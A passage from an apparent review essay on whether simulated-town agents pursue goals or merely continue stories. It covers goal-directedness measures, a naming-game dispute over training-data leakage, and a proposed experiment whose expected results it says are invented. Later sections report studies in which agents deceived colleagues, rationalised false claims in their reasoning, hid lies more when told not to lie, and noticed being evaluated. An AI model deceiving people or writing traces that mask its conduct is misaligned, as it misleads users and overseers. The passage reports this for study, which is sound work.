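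The storyteller can have a lot of freedom. Rajesh, Togelius and Charity (2025) built a system that writes stories from a simulation environment and can also produce an "alternate universe" of an environment with an established theme. If one world can yield several stories, the teller chooses among them, which is close to what happened to Mira.

These systems are weaker evidence than they look. Their designers want stories that people enjoy reading, with tension and an ending, which is a much higher standard than events linked by cause and apparent aims. A simulated town could meet the lower standard without a director. The systems do show that experienced builders don't rely on the model's sense of story to organise many characters over a long time. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that a model left to write 60 days of village life mostly repeated itself.

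*Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (Yi Wang and Max Kreminski, 2025) also provides direct evidence about motives. It tested models on narrative planning problems, which require reaching a given ending through permitted actions. A solution is causally sound if each action is possible when it happens. It has character intentionality if the characters act only for reasons of their own, so that a king doesn't hand over his crown merely because the ending needs it. Models of GPT-4's level could produce causally sound stories on a small scale. Character intentionality and conflict between characters' plans were much harder to achieve, and required models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through complex problems.

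This divides the story prior into two abilities. The first is knowing what usually happens next, which a model learns easily from text. The second is making each event follow from what somebody wants, which seems to need something closer to planning and improves with training on tasks with checkable results. Today's best models are much stronger than those Wang and Kreminski tested, so the towns they simulate may have plots in which motives last longer. That would not clearly support the story explanation, because the improvement would come from the same training that could give a model goals. The Grok variant in Emergence World, which produced most of the abandoned bribes, answers without reasoning first.

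On Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, people often shaped the story. Every agent there has a human owner, who sets it up and can tell it what to post. The plot that alarmed people most was the agents' wish for private channels, but Kahn reported that the most viral screenshots of it were marketing or fabrication, so people wrote its most dramatic parts.

Other posts on Moltbook may well have come from agents continuing science fiction, as Mollick suggested. But an owner who likes science fiction would write much the same post as an unprompted agent, and readers shared the posts that frightened them. Because owners prompt some posts and readers select which ones spread, a theme's popularity on the site is weak evidence of how often agents produce it unprompted.

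Emergence World is better evidence, because Akkil and colleagues describe no such intervention during the runs. They advertise "No scripts" on their project page, and nobody seems to have written Mira's lines, but people wrote her ambition, the menu that offered romantic partner as a relationship, and the arson tool, whose description mentions revenge. After the run, other people chose a love affair, three fires and a vote as the events worth telling from the roughly 3,300 things she did.

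## How to tell a continued story from a pursued goal

Even the complete log of Mira's roughly 3,300 actions would not show why she took them, because all four explanations predict a similar log. More generally, Li and Tao (2026) explain in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many hidden decision rules can produce equally plausible text, so a convincing transcript doesn't reveal which rule produced it.

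Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, distinguish two properties that builders of such simulations often confuse. A simulation has generative sufficiency if it can reproduce a phenomenon. It has mechanistic plausibility if there are good grounds to think that it produces the phenomenon in the same way as the real process. They quote an example from Craver, who writes on scientific explanation, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way. Much of the early work relied on ratings of believability, which are evidence only of sufficiency. To support a claim of mechanistic plausibility, a researcher has to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real process, so that an experiment could prove the claim wrong.

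Zhao and colleagues discuss simulations meant to explain human societies, but the same distinction applies to what happens inside a simulated town. A story-completion prior may be enough to produce a Valentine's party without being what produced the one in Smallville. Finding out what produced it is easier than answering their question in one respect, because researchers can change a town's program and run it again.

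Without such changes, an observer has little evidence to work with. We can often tell what a dog believes from what it does, because we have good guesses about what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's wants are often as uncertain as its beliefs. Mira's vote for her own removal fits a wish for coherence, but she could also have wanted to stay and mistakenly believed the vote would fail.

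### The dispute over the naming game

The closest published dispute concerns a much simpler simulation than a town. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran populations of language-model agents through the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form, and later defended their findings in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. The program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name, such as F or J, from a short list. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The prompt contains the agent's score and the choices in its past rounds, and it states that each player wants as many points as possible. It describes a 100-round game with "Player 2" and doesn't mention the population or that the partner changes.

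Populations of agents running on Claude 3.5 and on three generations of Meta's Llama all settled on a shared name, although nobody had instructed them to agree as a group. Agents that had no preference between the names when tested alone still favoured some names over others as a population, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. A small minority that always used a different name could also make the whole population switch to it.

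*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes two objections. The first is that the code contributes to the result. After a match, it makes both agents drop every other name, so another match on the same name becomes more likely whatever the model contributes. The more serious objection is that the models' training data probably includes the scientific literature on such games, so an agent may recognise the game and reproduce the outcome it has read about.

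To check this, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge on one name. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the record would look the same whether the models were organising themselves or repeating what they had learned in training. Isabella's party presents the same difficulty.

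In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues said that dropping the other names is a standard part of the game. This step helps explain how two agents come to agree, but not how pairs that have settled on different names end up sharing one. They also asked each model five times whether it was playing against a single player or a whole population, and every model answered each time that it had one opponent.

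The best strategy with a single partner would keep a population divided. If 24 agents paired off, each pair settled on F or J with equal probability, and no agent ever changed, the chance that all 12 pairs chose the same name would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or 1 in 2,048. The real populations converged, so their agents must have adjusted when they met partners who used another name.

The committed minority is the best evidence in the reply. Once everyone uses F, an agent following the textbook would stay with F, and the minority would fail. A memorised ending also doesn't easily explain why some populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their agreed name for a stronger one with no minority pushing them.

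Barrie and Törnberg concede that social simulation with language models is still a promising field and that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that training data may spoil other experiments. When they informally asked models about the ultimatum game, most of the models said they had based their choices on the published literature. They also accept that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model has already learned about a game.

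I think the reply succeeds against the claim that the agents were acting out a known group result. It doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that each agent's choices came from what the model had read about coordination. The reply and the weaker claim could both be true. Similarly, stock reactions in a simulated town might add up to a plot that nobody had written before.

The naming game has an advantage over simulated towns, because nothing in the training text determines whether F or J should win, whereas much of it describes what happens to arsonists. A new game that the models can't have seen, or strict control over the training data, would convince Barrie and Törnberg. They doubt that disguising a known game with unusual symbols would be enough, because the models would still recognise its structure.

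Recognising an experiment doesn't always lead a model to repeat its result. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) reran a 2008 experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. Higher forecasts push the price up. The asset's dividends make it worth 60, but most of the human groups drove the price to several times that before it crashed. When asked, Gemini 3 Flash identified the experiment and its main result, yet six copies of it forecast 60 every time. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing the experiment and produced bubbles rather like the human ones. OpenAI's o3 recognised the experiment and also produced bubbles, so recall could still matter for some models.

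### Four tests and what each explanation predicts

The committed minority was informative because a memorised ending could not accommodate the change it introduced. Four changes to a simulated town could similarly distinguish between explanations of its plots.

| Change | Story completion | Memory and planning | Goals | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a character's plan | Takes a detour if the genre calls for one | Keeps trying while the program supplies the plan | Finds another route, however dull | Succeeds no more often than characters who never had the plan |
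| Keep the decisions and change the genre | Choices change with the genre | Choices stay the same | Means may vary, but the outcome sought stays the same | Choices stay the same, and readers tell a different story |
| Remove evocative names and dramatic tools | Plots become rarer | Little changes | The character reaches the outcome by other means | Acts stay the same, and fewer readers see a plot |
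| Give the same program to models that have read more or less fiction | More fiction gives more plots, and more familiar ones | Plots stay the same | Persistence depends on ability and training on tasks | Readers find plots about equally often |

Researchers have blocked agents' plans on a small scale. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had models build towers from blocks. In one task, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild mostly matched their ranking on a more general measure, which compares what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

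goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Everitt and colleagues estimated full ability by testing each skill separately, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements. In an invented example, if random choices give a tower of 15 cm and the model's skills would allow 19 cm, a model that builds 18 cm scores 0.75 because it gained 3 cm of a possible 4. Accounting for skill partly solves the problem that a weak model might pursue a goal and fail to reach it. Most models scored below 1, often because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the measure covers only goals stated in the prompt.

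In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a small maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. A maze has hardly any story in it, so this result meets both conditions of the working test for a goal, at least for an outcome stated in the prompt. The case was easy, though, because the prompt explained what the key and the door were for and the agent could see the whole maze. Nobody seems to have systematically blocked agents' plans in a simulated town.

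Wang and colleagues changed the genre for single players, and the mix of actions changed too, but they didn't test whether a player kept pursuing the same outcome. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or mirrored their mazes, which changes how a maze looks but not how hard it is, the agent did equally well.

The mazes also provide evidence on story cues, because Arghal and colleagues left a key in some of them after removing the door. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short paths, the agent picked up a key lying on one of them in 67.3% of runs. With a key present, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without one. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent had a goal, but a habit learned from its training text sometimes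 interfered with it.

Removing story cues from a simulated town is hard because the changes can introduce other cues. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that look after the crew of a simulated habitat. Early on, they took placeholder names as evidence of a test, and one that saw equipment readings of zero reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Renaming Flora "Agent 7" could therefore replace cues that suggest a thriller with cues that suggest a test. An experimenter would do better to give her an ordinary name and a tool description that mentions neither revenge nor chaos.

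Saxena and colleagues ran a useful comparison for the last test, although they didn't vary exposure to fiction. They gave 15 models the same instructions and short memory. Five formed bubbles, three stayed at or very near 60, and seven did neither. The choice of model clearly affects the outcome when the program stays the same, but these models differed in much more than their training text. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning, though its training had not changed.

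A proper test would train two models on texts that differ only in the amount of fiction, then run both in the same simulated town. Tice and colleagues did something similar with texts about AI, but their models answered two-choice questions and would probably be too weak to play a resident for days. Removing fiction may also leave a model with a poorer understanding of people, and it could write fewer plots for that reason rather than because it lacks a stock of stories.

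### A proposal for the blocked plan

The following experiment is a proposal, and its expected results are invented for illustration. In a town like Smallville, a resident named Ruth wants eight people, including herself, to meet at five o'clock. She has invited them to the café, but at noon a burst pipe closes it until the next day. The town hall lends its meeting room to anyone who fills in a form, and the form is one of about forty tools that Ruth can use. The program records a success if eight residents, including Ruth, are in one room at five, so no reader has to judge the outcome.

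The experimenters would write the history of the two days before noon in three styles: a romantic comedy, a tragedy full of bad omens and a plain record. All three would contain the same facts and the same sentence stating Ruth's aim. Each style would have ten different texts, since a single tragic text might differ from a comic one in ways unrelated to style. In half of the runs, the program would put Ruth's aim into every prompt. In the other half, it would store the aim once in her memory list and retrieve it only when it scored highly enough. Combining the three styles with the two ways of supplying the aim gives six conditions.

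Two checks are also necessary. In one, Ruth has no such aim, which shows how often eight people gather anyway. In the other, the prompt tells Ruth to use the form, which shows whether the model can do it at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about this many runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

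For rates of 60% and 40%, n is about 94. Using 100 runs for each of the six conditions and two checks makes 800 in total. Runs that share a text aren't fully independent, so a pilot might show that more texts are needed. Each run needs a fresh town, because the residents of one town influence one another.

| If the main cause is | Comedy | Tragedy | Plain record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story completion | 80% / 75% | 35% / 30% | 45% / 40% |
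| Memory and planning | 80% / 25% | 80% / 25% | 80% / 25% |
| A goal | 80% / 75% | 80% / 75% | 80% / 75% |
| The observer | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

In each cell, the rate with a constant reminder comes before the rate without one. The observer row assumes that eight people also gather in 10% of the towns where Ruth has no aim.

The tragedy matters most because the story and goal explanations both predict success in the comedy, where a ruined party would normally take place after all. A mixed result is likely, such as Ruth succeeding in 80% of comedies, 70% of plain records and 55% of tragedies, against 10% without the aim. That would mean she was pursuing the gathering in all three, and that the style of the story affected how well she did it. If she also failed when told to use the form, the experiment would show only that the model was too weak.

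The tragic texts pose a difficulty, because even someone with a real goal might sensibly give up if her neighbours kept telling her the evening was doomed. The omens would have to set a tragic tone without giving Ruth any reason to think the meeting room is unavailable.

### What a model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the experimenters could save what Ruth's model wrote when the café closed. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with such a reasoning trace, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of why she acted as she did.

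In one simulation, agents divide up work on behalf of four employees at a company. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in confidence that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Other agents keep asking for reasons, and the prompt forbids revealing private matters. In seven models with readable reasoning, 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those misled their colleagues about why.

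Forty-one agents made false claims, and 20 of them had first written that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then argued themselves out of their doubt. One reasoned that calling Carol "strong" for the other task would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that it was "not a lie". Someone who read only the end of that trace would think the claim was an honest mistake.

Taraz and colleagues then added an instruction never to lie. Among 100 agents, the number that made false claims barely changed, from 30 to 28, but the number that did so without admitting it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. The effect is small, but it suggests that an instruction can change what a model writes about its conduct without changing the conduct much.

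Traces can also be accurate. In another version, a colleague asks Alice for a meeting at four, the only time Bob is free, and her agent can use the clash as an excuse not to meet Bob. Another model examined the reasoning in 14 runs where the agent presented the clash as fixed, and found that all 14 traces named Bob as the real reason. Taraz and colleagues confirmed this motive by also running the scenario with Alice having nothing against Bob. Her agent then moved or declined the other meeting in 58 of 62 runs. That comparison would be convincing even without the traces, and the towns in which Ruth has no aim would provide the same kind of comparison.

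A trace is also text that the model continues, and novels often include characters' private thoughts. One of Taraz and colleagues' agents concluded that any reason it gave would be either false or revealing, quoted *Hamlet*, and sent no message. Silence was a reasonable choice, so we can't tell from the quotation whether the agent was weighing its options or playing someone who was. Models also sometimes don't do what they conclude they should do in their traces. In the tower experiment by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

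Traces are hardest to interpret when a model comments on the set-up. Taraz and colleagues often saw agents write that they were being evaluated, and some passages attributed an event to whoever wrote the scenario. Suppose Ruth's model wrote that the author had burst the pipe to see what she would do. The model might know it is writing a story, but it might instead expect a test and want to pass it, or be repeating a remark that is common in texts about AI evaluations. The remark would also be correct, because an experimenter did burst the pipe. But it would not show whether the thought affected what Ruth did next. In Taraz and colleagues' experiments, awareness of being evaluated did not stop agents from deceiving.

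Agents can also be wrong to believe they are in a simulation. Taraz and colleagues cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation while they were acting on the real internet. It also doesn't prove much if a model never mentions a simulation. After the habitat's builders corrected its cues, the agents used the word "simulation" or a variant of it only three times in their reports from 672 episodes, and never to claim they were in one. The builders caution that the corrections changed what the agents wrote, which doesn't guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

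Arghal and colleagues examined a model's internal activity to try to avoid relying on what it writes. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from that activity, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so the agent may often have been heading for the goal with a faulty map. But they have not shown that the agent uses this map. Its moves didn't change when they altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once.
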